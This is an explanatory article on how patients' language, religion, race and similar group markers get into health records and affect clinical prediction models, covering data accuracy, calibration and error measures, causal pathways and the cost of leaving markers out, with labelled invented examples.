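# Language, religion and other group markers as predictors in clinical models

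## Clinical prediction models and the group markers in patient records

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years or death during the current hospital stay. Doctors have used simple versions for decades. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, reviewed 690 such tools on the medical website MDCalc and found that they had a median of five inputs. Age was the most common input, used in 32.6% of the tools, while race or ethnicity was used in 13 (1.9%). Models built with machine learning can use far more of the electronic record, including the free text of doctors' and nurses' notes, and the patient's language, religion, race and ethnicity are often available there.

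A group marker is a recorded field or piece of text that reveals a patient's social group. A proxy reveals the group less directly. For example, someone who knows the city can often make a fair guess at a patient's ethnicity from their postcode.

Developers build a model by using past patients' records to fit a rule that links the inputs to a recorded outcome, called the label. The label can be wrong, as when a patient with undiagnosed diabetes is labelled "no diabetes". The rule's prediction for a new patient is roughly the outcome rate among similar past patients. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, stress that risk is a rate in a group of similar people and can't be measured directly in one person, as blood pressure can. The same patient's risk changes, often greatly, with how "similar" is defined. Adding a group marker to the inputs changes who counts as similar.

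A predicted probability affects a patient's care only when someone attaches an action to it. For statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, the cut-offs are public. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the American guideline of March 2026. For most adults, the doctor concentrates on lifestyle if the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is below 3%, and discusses a statin with the patient if it is between 3% and 5%. The guideline recommends a statin from 5% and a high-intensity statin from 10%. A patient whose estimate rises from 4.8% to 5.2% therefore moves from a discussion to a recommendation, even if almost nothing about their body has changed.

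Small changes of this sort affect many people when applied across a country. Nearly 25 million more US adults qualify for a statin under the 2026 guideline than under the previous one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The new formula alone does not explain this increase, because the guideline also changed the thresholds, and the largest increase came among middle-aged people with a low ten-year but a raised thirty-year risk.

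Unlike the old formula, the new one, PREVENT, does not require the patient's race. In *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece in Undark, the hospital doctor LaShyra Nolen recalled that when she used the old formula at the end of a visit, her screen showed the query "Black, White, or other?", and she had to ask the patient or guess.

### How the markers get into the record

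Elsewhere, too, staff often record group markers by asking or guessing. Most markers are first entered at registration, when a clerk asks the patient at the front desk or the patient fills in an online form. The answer can stay in the file for years.

*Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record* (Ford, Bodley and colleagues, 2025) checked the language field at three community hospitals in Toronto, where staff must ask about preferred language at registration. One investigator went from room to room asking a single question and compared the answers for 323 patients with the record. For 41% of these patients, a substitute decision-maker answered. The record was correct for 86 (69%) of the 124 patients who preferred a language other than English, and wrong for only 7 of the 199 who preferred English. An entry such as "Tamil" is thus nearly always right,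 but "English" is partly a default, since 38 of the 230 patients with that entry preferred another language. An earlier audit of two academic hospitals in the same city, which Ford and colleagues cite, found that the record identified 81% of patients who preferred another language at one hospital and 12% at the other. If a model were trained at the first hospital and used at the second, the language field would have the same name but would in effect be a different variable.

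The need for an interpreter usually has its own field. Heaney-Huls, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Data Collection Practices to Advance Standardization and Interoperability*, interviewed American software developers, health systems and public bodies about how this field is filled in. Staff may enter the need when they book the appointment, the patient may report it when preregistering online, or staff may enter it when the patient arrives and call an interpreter then. After the visit, a member of the care team may also write in the notes that an interpreter took part. The same fact about the patient can therefore appear in the language field, the interpreter field and free text, so deleting the language field leaves it in the other two.

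Records of religion are patchier. At a New York cancer hospital, patients stated their affiliation at their first outpatient visit and the entry carried over to later admissions, according to *Palliative Care and EOL Care Utilization in Hospitalized Adults of Dharmic Religions*. The registration system had no option for Jainism, so the researchers had to find Jain patients through the chaplains' notes. In the mental health services of a Sydney hospital, Jones and Best (2025), in *How are the Spiritual Resources and Needs of Mental Health Consumers Identified*, found the religion field set to "none" for 102 of 205 patients and unknown or blank for another 39. Remarks in the notes fill some of the gap, such as an entry recording a man's weekly attendance at a named church. But only 17 of the records held anything explicit about spiritual life, and staff said they often discussed it in team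 meetings without writing it down.

What a chart says about religion also depends on who wrote it. *Neonatologists' Perspectives on Exploring Parental Spirituality in Prenatal Consultations* covers the charts of 45 women who expected an extremely premature baby or one with a potentially life-limiting condition. Fourteen charts had religious content. The neonatologists had written none of it, and the social workers mostly stated only an affiliation, but wherever the palliative care team took part, the chart described the family's religious background. A sentence about faith in such a chart is therefore also evidence that palliative care was involved, and a model trained on the text could easily fail to distinguish the two. Chaplains' registers pose a similar problem. The register used in *Documented rituals in pediatric intensive care* gives the date and type of each ritual, including baptism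 and anointing, which families may well request when they fear that a child will die.

Most patient record systems have fields for race and ethnicity, but the quality of the entries varies. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of three Michigan child health systems with what 4,333 parents reported. Exact agreement on race ranged from 41% to 78%. Part of the problem was that the systems used different lists of racial categories, with 6, 17 and 49 options. Merging these into a few broad groups raised agreement to between 79% and 88%. Race was missing for 2% to 10% of children. Among children whose parents called them Hispanic, the record matched for 81% in the best system and 33% in the worst. Freed and colleagues add that staff who feel uncomfortable asking the question may enter their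 own best assessment of the child.

Among adults, *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found a smaller mismatch, 13% for race and 6% for ethnicity, though in only 117 patients. Old category lists are also a problem. NHS England acknowledges in its *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan* that its national guidance still refers in most cases to 2001 census codes.

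A lot of research in this area relies on MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital, which researchers can use free of charge. Its third version, MIMIC-III, records patients' language, religion and ethnicity alongside their vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and clinical notes. In *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality and Use of Machine Learning*, Edhi, Haddad and colleagues (2025) studied 38,578 adults in MIMIC-III and found that race or ethnicity was unknown for 12.56%. After adjustment for other factors, those patients had a 90-day death rate about 1.38 times that of the rest, which makes the missing entry itself a predictor of death. One plausible reason is that the sickest patients cannot answer questions when they arrive, although the study does not establish this. A language model that searched the discharge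 notes could identify a race or ethnicity for only a tenth of the unknown group, with nearly 80% accuracy. Missing entries can be far more common in other datasets, such as the data behind one end-of-life model, where ethnicity was missing for most patients.

### Four measures, ten patients

The ten patients below are invented. The model that produced their risks did not use language as an input, and the hospital acts on any risk of 40% or more.

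| Patient | Preferred language | Predicted risk | Hospital acts? | Outcome occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| B | Tamil | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| C | English | 60% | Yes | No |
| D | English | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| E | English | 40% | Yes | No |
| F | Tamil | 30% | No | No |
| G | Tamil | 25% | No | Yes |
| H | English | 20% | No | No |
| I | Tamil | 15% | No | No |
| J | Tamil | 10% | No | No |

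AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Pairing each of the four patients who had the outcome with each of the six who did not gives 24 pairs. In 20 of them, the patient who had the outcome had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Patients A to E have an average predicted risk of 60%, and three of the five had the outcome. Patients F to J average 20%, and one of the five had it. The model is therefore well calibrated across these two bands. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if every risk it predicts is twice as high as it should be.

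The other two measures depend on the threshold. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag. Four patients had the outcome (A, B, D and G) and the model missed G, so the rate is 25%. Some sources instead report sensitivity, which is 100% minus the false negative rate, or 75% here. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who went on to have the outcome, which is three of five, or 60%.

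When the table is split by language, the AUC is again 0.83 within each group, so the model seems to rank patients equally well in both. But it is poorly calibrated within each group. The average predicted risk is 30% for Tamil speakers and 50% for English speakers, yet two of the five patients in each group had the outcome. The model understates risk for Tamil speakers and overstates it for English speakers, and the two errors cancel in the total. The one patient it missed speaks Tamil. Ten patients are too few to prove anything, but the same result in ten thousand would be a serious finding.

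Unequal error rates alone are weaker evidence, because even a correct model can produce them. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups for *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, a 2024 consensus statement from a panel of 14 experts. They tested the same formula that had generated the outcomes, so its predicted risks were exactly right for every patient. The outcome was more common in one group (13.0% against 7.1%), but calibration was perfect in both and the AUCs were within 0.001 of each other. At a 10% risk threshold, the formula still missed 58% of cases in the lower-risk group and 22% in the higher-risk group, with positive predictive values of 14% and 18% respectively.

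Developers also cannot tune such differences away without a trade-off. In an example from Paulus and Kent, a test with the same error rates in two groups has a positive predictive value of 50% where the outcome rate is 20%, and about 63% where the rate is 30%. For a positive result to mean the same thing in both groups, the false positive rate in the second would have to rise from 20% to about 39%. Ladin and colleagues therefore recommend AUC and calibration for comparing groups. However, all of these measures are calculated as if the label were correct, so they cannot reveal a label that is wrong more often for one group.

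### Using a marker to predict and using it to check

The split by language required the language field, even though the model had never used it. A marker can be a model input, in which case changing the entry from "English" to "Tamil" may change a patient's predicted risk. If the marker is not an input, an auditor can still use it to sort the finished predictions into groups and compare them. People who object to using a marker as an input often have good reason to want it for auditing, and removing it from the inputs is no reason to stop collecting it.

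Ladin and colleagues ask developers to routinely report performance by racial and ethnic group, and to keep auditing any model that distributes resources. They regret that some calculators have dropped race without anyone showing how well the new version is calibrated in each group. Such checks seem to be rare. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites Ingraham and colleagues, who found an equity analysis in only 5 of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery.

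Errors in the language field also affect any audit that uses it. An auditor working from Toronto's records would place 38 patients who preferred another language in the English group, which would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Polar and non-polar decisions

Whether a marker belongs among the inputs depends partly on what the prediction is for. For example, a low-risk person who takes a statin for decades bears the cost and side effects for little benefit, while a high-risk person who goes without one may have an avoidable heart attack. Errors in either direction hurt the patient, so the patient's only interest is in an accurate prediction. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar.

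Using a model to help rank candidates for a donor organ, by contrast, is a polar decision. There are too few organs for the patients who could benefit, and each candidate wants a high place whatever the true figure, because refusal is plainly worse for the person refused. People can also prefer a low score, as when it helps to decide whether to commit them to hospital against their will. The same model can inform both polar and non-polar decisions. For example, doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplant. Ladin and colleagues warn that a non-polar decision can become polar when resources run short.

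For non-polar decisions, their panel would allow race as an input only if its effect is statistically robust, adds information that other obtainable facts don't supply, and is large enough to change the decision for some patients. For rationing, the panel mainly asks whether including race reduces disparities. This is more permissive than the position Paulus and Kent took in 2020. They compared rationing to bank lending, where using race would be unethical even if it made predictions much better, and presumed that similar principles held in medicine. By 2024 the panel, which included Kent, could point to the Covid pandemic, when some US states promoted models that used race to help decide who should get scarce treatments first. Models that omitted race could have given higher-risk minority patients the same priority as lower-risk White patients.

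The panel dealt with race and ethnicity in an American setting. Paulus and Kent suggest that their argument may extend to religion and national origin, but applying the panel's conditions to a patient's religion or preferred language is an extrapolation. Even for race, Ladin and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial gain in accuracy may bring only a modest clinical benefit. The question is when the added accuracy justifies using a marker, since a marker that improves a model can still be a poor reason to treat one patient differently from another, and leaving it out can also do harm.

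## Why a patient's language or religion can predict a health outcome

A group marker improves a prediction only when it carries information that the other inputs lack. Language and religion can carry information about at least five things: the genes a patient has inherited, the treatments and practices their beliefs rule out or require, the conditions they live in, the care they get, and what staff test for and write down. All of these appear in the data as differences in outcome rates between groups. If every patient began to receive equal care, some of these differences would persist and others would disappear. In most cases, a hospital could measure something closer to the cause than language or religion.

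### Inherited risk

*Identifying Ashkenazi Jewish BRCA1/2 founder variants* (Tennen, Laskey and colleagues, 2020) reports that harmful variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 give a woman a 45–85% chance of breast cancer by the age of 70. Between 1 in 300 and 1 in 800 people in the general population carry such a variant. Among Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived mostly in central and eastern Europe, about 1 in 40 people carry one of just three variants. A woman with this ancestry is therefore roughly 8 to 20 times as likely to be a carrier as someone in the general population, if nothing else is known about her. BOADICEA, the model behind the online cancer-risk tool CanRisk, accordingly uses Ashkenazi descent as an input, along with family history and many other factors (*Role of Breast Cancer Risk Estimation Models*).

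A patient's recorded language can also carry genetic information. *BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation predictions using the BOADICEA and BRCAPRO models* explains that about six million French-Canadians in Quebec descend from some 10,000 immigrants, and that a variant that is rare elsewhere can become common in a population with so few founders. In a Montreal hospital, "French" in the language field is presumably weak evidence about a patient's genes.

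Equal care would not change who inherits a variant, although closer surveillance and preventive surgery can greatly reduce the number of carriers who develop cancer. A genetic test detects the variants directly, and once the result is known, ancestry adds little information about them. Ancestry also misses many carriers. Tennen and colleagues, who worked at the testing company 23andMe, looked at customers with at least one of the three variants. Of the 1,967 who answered a question about ancestry, 415 (21%) did not report being Jewish. Most of these had some detectable Ashkenazi ancestry in their DNA, often very little, but 157 had none. The question was a tick-box list, so some people may have left out an ancestry they knew about. A hospital's religion field would be an even cruder guide, because it leaves out non-religious people of Ashkenazi descent and includes converts and Jews of other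 origins.

### Belief and practice

Religion can also affect which treatments a patient accepts. Until September 2026, Jehovah's Witnesses refused transfusions of red cells, plasma, platelets and white cells as well as whole blood. *Maternal Mortality and Severe Maternal Morbidity Among Jehovah's Witnesses and Others Declining Blood Products* (Green, Abelman and colleagues, 2026) covers 160,516 pregnancies at seven New York hospitals that ask every patient on admission whether she refuses blood products. One of the 373 Witnesses who refused died, compared with seven of the roughly 159,400 patients who did not refuse. The risk ratio is 61, but it rests on a single death among the Witnesses who refused, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 7.5 to 498.

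Severe complications are more common, so they give a steadier estimate. Severe complications other than transfusion occurred in 3.5% of the Witnesses and 1.6% of the patients who accepted blood. After adjustment for other illnesses, insurance, preferred language and several other factors, the odds ratio was 1.82 (0.98 to 3.07), where 1 would mean no difference.

The link is harder to find in heart surgery. *Outcomes of cardiac surgery in Jehovah's Witness patients* covers ten comparative studies that gave in-hospital death rates, and none reported a significant difference between Witnesses and other patients. One possible reason is that a surgical team can prepare for a planned operation and turn down the riskiest patients, whereas a haemorrhage in childbirth often comes without warning. Small studies can also easily miss a real difference.

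Because patients themselves choose to refuse blood products, equal care would not remove the link between religion and outcome, though good blood-saving technique might weaken it. But a patient's recorded religion is a poor substitute for asking whether they accept blood. Of the 1,107 patients in New York who refused blood products, 734 did not identify as Jehovah's Witnesses.

On 18 September 2026, the Jehovah's Witnesses' governing body left the decision about red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets to each member's conscience, according to the organisation's press release, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*. The ban on whole blood remains, but hospitals mostly transfuse the separate components. The link that a model learned from older records between "Jehovah's Witness" and refusal may now weaken, though nobody can yet know by how much. Asking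 patients directly whether they would accept a transfusion would still work.

Fasting in Ramadan is a different case because the risk recurs for one month each year. Muslims who fast take no food or drink from dawn to sunset for 29 or 30 days. In people who take insulin or certain other diabetes drugs, this can cause dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia). *A population-based study of diabetes and its characteristics* (2004) surveyed 12,243 patients with diabetes in 13 countries with sizeable Muslim populations. Among them, 78.7% of patients with type 2 diabetes and 42.8% of those with type 1 had fasted for at least 15 days. Severe hypoglycaemia was several times as frequent in Ramadan as in other months, at 0.14 episodes a month against 0.03 in type 1, and 0.03 against 0.004 in type 2.

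Treatment can change this link substantially. *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) during Ramadan* cites a later systematic review that found less hypoglycaemia during Ramadan than before it, especially among patients on newer diabetes drugs. A model trained on the older data would predict too much hypoglycaemia for these patients.

Doctors can ask patients whether they intend to fast, but they can't assume that patients will follow advice not to. In a Pakistani study, *Safety of high-risk diabetic patients during Ramadan*, 52 of 130 patients fasted although their doctors had advised against it. Clinics in Abu Dhabi have added to their record system a risk score for patients who intend to fast, based on facts such as kidney function, past hypoglycaemia and how long the patient has had diabetes. *Validation of the IDF-DAR risk assessment tool for Ramadan fasting* (Alketbi, Afandi and colleagues,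 2025) used the score on 435 patients and followed what happened to them. Hospital admissions, hypoglycaemia or symptoms that forced patients to break the fast affected 8.0% of the low-risk group, 16.9% of the moderate-risk group and 19.8% of the high-risk group. The score predicted these events poorly, with an AUC of 0.61. Still, all of these patients had at least tried to fast, so the religion field would presumably have been the same for nearly all of them and could not have separated those at higher risk from the rest.

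### Living conditions

Early in the Covid pandemic, Latino residents were 38.9% of California's population but 55.6% of its cases and 46.6% of its deaths. Lu, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing*, list likely reasons, including jobs that people could not do from home, crowded housing and lack of health insurance. These figures are for ethnicity, so they do not show whether "Spanish" in a patient's language field carries some of the same information, though it plausibly does.

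Much of this difference would remain even if hospitals treated all patients equally, because many of its causes act before the patient arrives. Hospitals can ask about housing, work and transport, but getting the answers takes time. In *Predicting Social Determinants of Health in Patient Navigation*, Iacobelli, Yang and colleagues (2023) used records from a programme in Chicago's Chinatown where patient navigators help women get cancer screening. Navigators often need several conversations before a patient mentions a problem with money or transport, so the researchers tried to predict such barriers from demographic details, language and the navigators' notes. The best model was right 71.3% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied widely between barriers.

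The best evidence on religion and living conditions comes from whole populations. *Mortality differences and inequalities within and between 'protected characteristics' groups* followed a Scottish cohort from 1991 to 2009. After adjustment for age, people raised in the Church of Scotland had a death rate 0.72 times that of the comparison group, and those raised in other Christian churches had a rate 0.53 times that of the comparison group. Adjusting for deprivation markedly reduced the differences between religious groups. *An analysis of Covid-19 deaths and equality in Northern Ireland* found no significant difference in Covid deaths between Catholics and other Christians from March to September 2020, after adjusting for age, sex and area of residence.

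Studies of religion among hospital patients are weaker. *Association between Socioeconomic Status and 30-Day and One-Year All-Cause Mortality after Surgery* reports that Protestants in South Korea had lower odds of dying within 30 days of surgery than non-religious patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.64 (0.48 to 0.87). But the researchers tested many characteristics and carried forward those that were significant on their own, which tends to turn up some links by chance. *Religiosity and Health Outcomes in a Cohort of Romanian Patients* reports that 1% of highly religious Covid inpatients died, against 14% of the others, but among its 112 patients that is one death against five. The study also used a questionnaire to measure religiosity, which a hospital's religion field does not record.

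Religious affiliation is associated with some traits that lower health risk and others that raise it. In *Religion and survival among European older adults*, people with a religious affiliation smoked and drank less than those without one, but they were older, less educated and less physically active. Most people in the sample had an affiliation, yet only 14% had taken part in a religious organisation in the previous month.

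### The quality of care

The usual explanation for why language predicts outcomes is that patients who cannot talk easily with staff may get worse care. The evidence is mixed. *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found six studies of limited English and death in hospital around the time of surgery. Five showed no significant association, and the sixth found higher mortality in a subgroup of patients having an aortic aneurysm repaired.

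The estimate is much larger for *Candida* infection of the bloodstream. *Non-English Preferred Language and Hospital Mortality in Candidemia* is a retrospective cohort study of 237 episodes, 54 of which ended in death in hospital. The adjusted odds of death were 3.22 times as high for patients who preferred a language other than English, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 10.08. The interval is wide because, judging by the percentages given, only about 19 episodes involved such patients. Missed communication could explain the result, as could later arrival at hospital or an illness that the adjustment left out.

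If poor communication explains the link between language and health outcomes, the link should be strongest among patients who need an interpreter and don't get one. Few datasets allow that comparison. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* examined language and inpatient deaths but could not establish whether patients had interpreters, because administrative data do not record it. It cites earlier work from California suggesting that hospitals rarely used interpreters.

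Interpreter need and use seem to matter for outcomes in studies that record them. One joint-replacement study in the surgical review separated patients with limited English by whether they needed an interpreter. Those who did were more likely than English speakers to go to a nursing or rehabilitation facility instead of home. The study found no such association for those who did not need one. *Assessing the Gaps in Medical Student Usages of Professional Interpreter Services* cites a study in which patients with limited English were readmitted more often if they had no interpreter.

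*Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* examined 412 calls that staff made to an emergency team for 229 hospitalized children who used a language other than English. Children with more than one interpreted conversation a day were transferred to intensive care after 55% of calls, compared with 63% for those with fewer (adjusted rate ratio 0.83, 0.73 to 0.95). The study found no association with adverse events or deaths. Interpreters were not assigned at random, so busier wards or sicker children could account for part of the difference.

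Any link between a patient's language or religion and their outcome that comes from worse care would disappear if care became equal. Until then, a model that uses the language field may correctly predict harm that the hospital could prevent. A record of whether the patient needs an interpreter is a more direct measure than their preferred language, and a record of whether an interpreter was present at each important conversation is better still.

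### What staff measure and write down

A model can only learn from events that someone recorded. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, point out that poorer patients receive fewer tests for some diseases and more often have their records split between hospitals. They describe a hypothetical model that ranks emergency patients for a bed partly by past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the model scores the patient as if they had never had it, and so underestimates their risk.

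A patient's language can lead to more or less testing. *Assessing the Gaps* cites a study in which adults with limited English who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain had three times the rate of abdominal CT scans, perhaps because doctors could not get a clear history. *English versus Non-English Language Preference and Computed Tomography Use* studied children with minor head injuries. In an exploratory analysis, those with a recorded preference for a language other than English had fewer CT scans in some situations where the decision was left to the doctor's judgement, though the groups were small. Short-term outcomes did not differ significantly by language among the study's 1,167 children.

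More scans find more disease, including disease that would never have caused trouble, so a model trained on diagnoses from abdominal scans could rate patients with limited English as sicker than they are. Follow-up can have the reverse effect. In a children's emergency department that the same paper cites, 58% of English-speaking parents later took their child to a doctor, against 40% of parents with limited English, so problems in the second group would more often go unrecorded. Equal testing and follow-up would remove such links. Meanwhile, developers can record who was tested and who had follow-up, which at least distinguishes patients found to have no disease from those who were never checked. The effect on the labels a model learns from is called label bias and is a large subject of its own.

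### One entry, several sources

Suppose a New York hospital's model assigns a higher risk to patients whose language is recorded as Russian. Age may be part of the reason if many of the city's Russian speakers arrived decades ago and are now old. Migration may also matter, because a patient's early medical records may be in another country. Some patients may have misunderstood their discharge instructions. And if most of these patients live near one hospital, their language partly indicates where they are treated, and hospitals differ in staffing and in how soon they send people home.

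*Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* (Yendluri, Restrepo Mejia and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The study used records from six hospitals in one health system and matched patients who spoke other languages with English speakers of similar age, sex, insurance and health. Among 729 patients whose broken hip was repaired with plates, screws or similar hardware, those who spoke another language stayed in hospital 0.95 days longer (0.28 to 1.62). Among 473 patients who received an artificial joint, those who spoke another language stayed 1.04 days less (0.09 to 1.99). Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly by language in either group.

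Grouping all non-English speakers together also hid differences between languages. After a repair, Spanish speakers stayed about as long as English speakers, while speakers of other languages stayed 1.7 days longer and accounted for the group's extra days. After a joint replacement, the shorter stay was clear only for Spanish speakers. Yendluri and colleagues suggest that family support, or hospitals better organised for Spanish speakers, may explain this, but they had no data on either, or on who had used an interpreter. Russian was among the most common of the other languages, but with only 32 repair patients and 14 joint replacement patients, there were too few Russian speakers for a useful separate estimate.

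Even a very precise estimate would not show why language predicts an outcome. In an invented example, 12% of Russian speakers and 6% of English speakers die at each of two hospitals. A model that has only the language field learns the same coefficient at both, corresponding to an odds ratio of about 2.1.

At the first hospital the cause is frailty, which is missing from the records. Frail patients die at a rate of 20% and others at 4%, and half of the Russian speakers are frail, compared with one in eight English speakers. At the second hospital the two groups are equally frail, but half of the Russian speakers describe their symptoms without an interpreter, and 18% of those patients die. Among the other half, 6% die, the same rate as among English speakers.

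If both hospitals then provided an interpreter for everyone, the death rate among Russian speakers would fall to 6% at the second hospital, and the old model would predict twice the true risk. At the first hospital, the death rate would not change and the model would still be accurate. One could not have distinguished the two hospitals beforehand from the language coefficient alone, but a record of frailty would have made this possible, because adding it to the model would have removed the coefficient at the first hospital and left it intact at the second.

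Adjusting for more variables helps only if they are the right ones. The *Candida* study adjusted for whether patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. If poor communication delayed treatment until some patients went into shock, that adjustment would remove from the estimate part of the harm the language barrier caused. Adjustment can also reverse a link. In *The Association between Acute Myocardial Infarction-Related Outcomes and the Ramadan Period*, heart attacks were less common among Muslims than among other people (2.04 against 3.03 per 1,000), but after adjustment they were about twice as common (5.49 against 2.77). The most likely reason is that the Muslim population was younger.

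Unlike a coefficient, an experiment can isolate one possible cause by changing it and leaving the rest alone. Lu and colleagues ran such an experiment in Santa Clara County, California, in the winter of 2020–21. They randomly assigned about half of 3,258 people with Covid who probably spoke Spanish to a team made up mainly of Spanish-speaking contact tracers. The others went to the usual staff, who could call a telephone interpreter.

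Because cases surged, the team handled only about a fifth of the people assigned to it. Even so, assignment raised the share of interviews finished on the same day by five percentage points. For people the team handled because of the assignment, interviews finished about 14 hours sooner. The share of interviews completed and the number of contacts named did not measurably change. Random assignment made the two groups similar in age, migration history and neighbourhood, so the time saved must have come from the change of staff. The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

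## What accuracy is lost when a marker is left out

Suppose a hospital discharges 5,000 patients and wants to offer extra follow-up to those at high risk of a serious complication. Of them, 1,000 speak a minority language and have a true risk of 20%. The other 4,000 have a true risk of 8%. The hospital offers follow-up to anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the hospital knows nothing else that helps predict complications.

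A model with the language field predicts a 20% risk of complications for minority-language patients and 8% for everyone else. The hospital therefore offers follow-up to the 1,000 minority-language patients and reaches 200 of the 520 people who will have a complication. If the developers delete the field and retrain the model with everything else unchanged, they get a masked model. It can only predict the average risk for every patient, which is 520 out of 5,000, or 10.4%. That is below the threshold, so nobody gets follow-up.

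The masked model is calibrated overall, since it predicts 520 complications and 520 occur. But it understates the risk of minority-language patients by 9.6 percentage points and overstates everyone else's by 2.4. The minority's error is larger because the average lies closer to the larger group's risk. If a group makes up a share *s* of the patients and its true risk differs from everyone else's by *d*, the masked prediction is off by (1 − *s*) × *d* for that group and by *s* × *d* for the others. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the error is 99% of the difference, compared with 1% for everyone else. The argument that models harm minorities by ignoring group membership rests mainly on this imbalance.

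Net benefit expresses the loss in terms of decisions. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted according to the threshold. A hospital that acts at 12% is in effect willing to make 88 unnecessary offers to reach 12 people who need one, so a false positive counts as 12/88 of a true positive. The net benefit is 200 − 800 × 12/88, or about 91, with the language field and zero without it.

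At some other thresholds, the field might make no difference. If the hospital acted at 5%, it would offer follow-up to everyone with either model, and if it acted at 25%, it would offer it to no one. At 10%, the hospital would offer follow-up to all 5,000 patients with the masked model, so the loss would be 4,000 offers to people whose risk was too low to justify one.

Real models have many other inputs, which can make up for some of the missing information. Several research teams have measured how much accuracy is still lost. Most of this work is on race and ethnicity.

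### Four models of cancer recurrence

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 people in Southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. Doctors can use the predicted risk of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor each patient. The researchers built four models from the same clinical inputs. One left out race and ethnicity. Another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. A third let them change the effect of every input, and the fourth was a set of models, one for each group.

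The masked model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its calibration slope for them was 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), where 1 is ideal and a higher number means the predictions are too close together. The model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. In the simplest model that included race, the slope was 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45).

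Khor and colleagues also counted missed recurrences at a threshold of 5%, which they set low because missing a recurrence is far worse than doing an unnecessary test. The table compares the masked model with the simplest model that included race, and gives net benefit as a percentage of the highest value any model could achieve.

| Group | Patients | Recurrence within three years | Missed without race | Missed with race | Net benefit without race | Net benefit with race |
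|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| All | 4,230 | 11.2% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Adding race hardly changed the total number of missed recurrences, but it changed which patients they affected. Judging by the rates in the table, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among White patients and nine or ten fewer among minority patients, about five of them in the Asian and Pacific Islander group. These numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. For Black patients, the interval for the share of recurrences missed was 2.1% to 15.5% without race and 1.8% to 13.4% with it.

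The net benefit results support including race less strongly than the calibration results do. Net benefit rose for two of the minority groups but fell for Black patients, whose calibration had improved most. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely scored 67.5%, better than any of the four models. The study is good evidence that leaving out race can make predictions less accurate for minority patients, but much weaker evidence that including it would improve care, because the differences in net benefit are small and have no confidence intervals.

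The two more complex models had a lower AUC than the masked model (0.73 against 0.75), probably because the smallest group had only about 60 recurrences, too few to estimate a separate set of coefficients well. That group also combined people of Chinese, Filipino, Indian and Hawaiian descent, among others, whose risks may differ.

### Who qualifies for a lung scan

Race made a larger difference in Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*. Their model estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain, on average, from three yearly CT scans. People gain more if they have a higher risk of dying from lung cancer or would otherwise live longer, and the model uses race to estimate both. After adjustment for smoking and other factors, African Americans die of lung cancer at 1.48 times the rate of White Americans,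 which raises their expected gain, but they die of all causes combined at 1.22 times the rate, which lowers it. Hispanic and Asian Americans have lower estimated rates of both lung cancer death and death from all causes than White Americans.

When the researchers retrained both parts without race, the model predicted only 72% as many lung cancer deaths among African Americans as actually occurred, compared with 103% before. For White Americans, who made up most of the training data, calibration hardly changed. The AUC hardly changed either, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have seen almost no loss.

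Under an American guideline, people qualify for screening if they are expected to gain at least 16.2 days of life from it. Removing race from the model reduced the number of African Americans who qualified by 413,813, or 39%, and increased the number of Hispanic Americans by 108% and Asian Americans by 73%. The African Americans who no longer qualified would have gained an average of 18.5 days each, compared with about 14 days for the people who became eligible.

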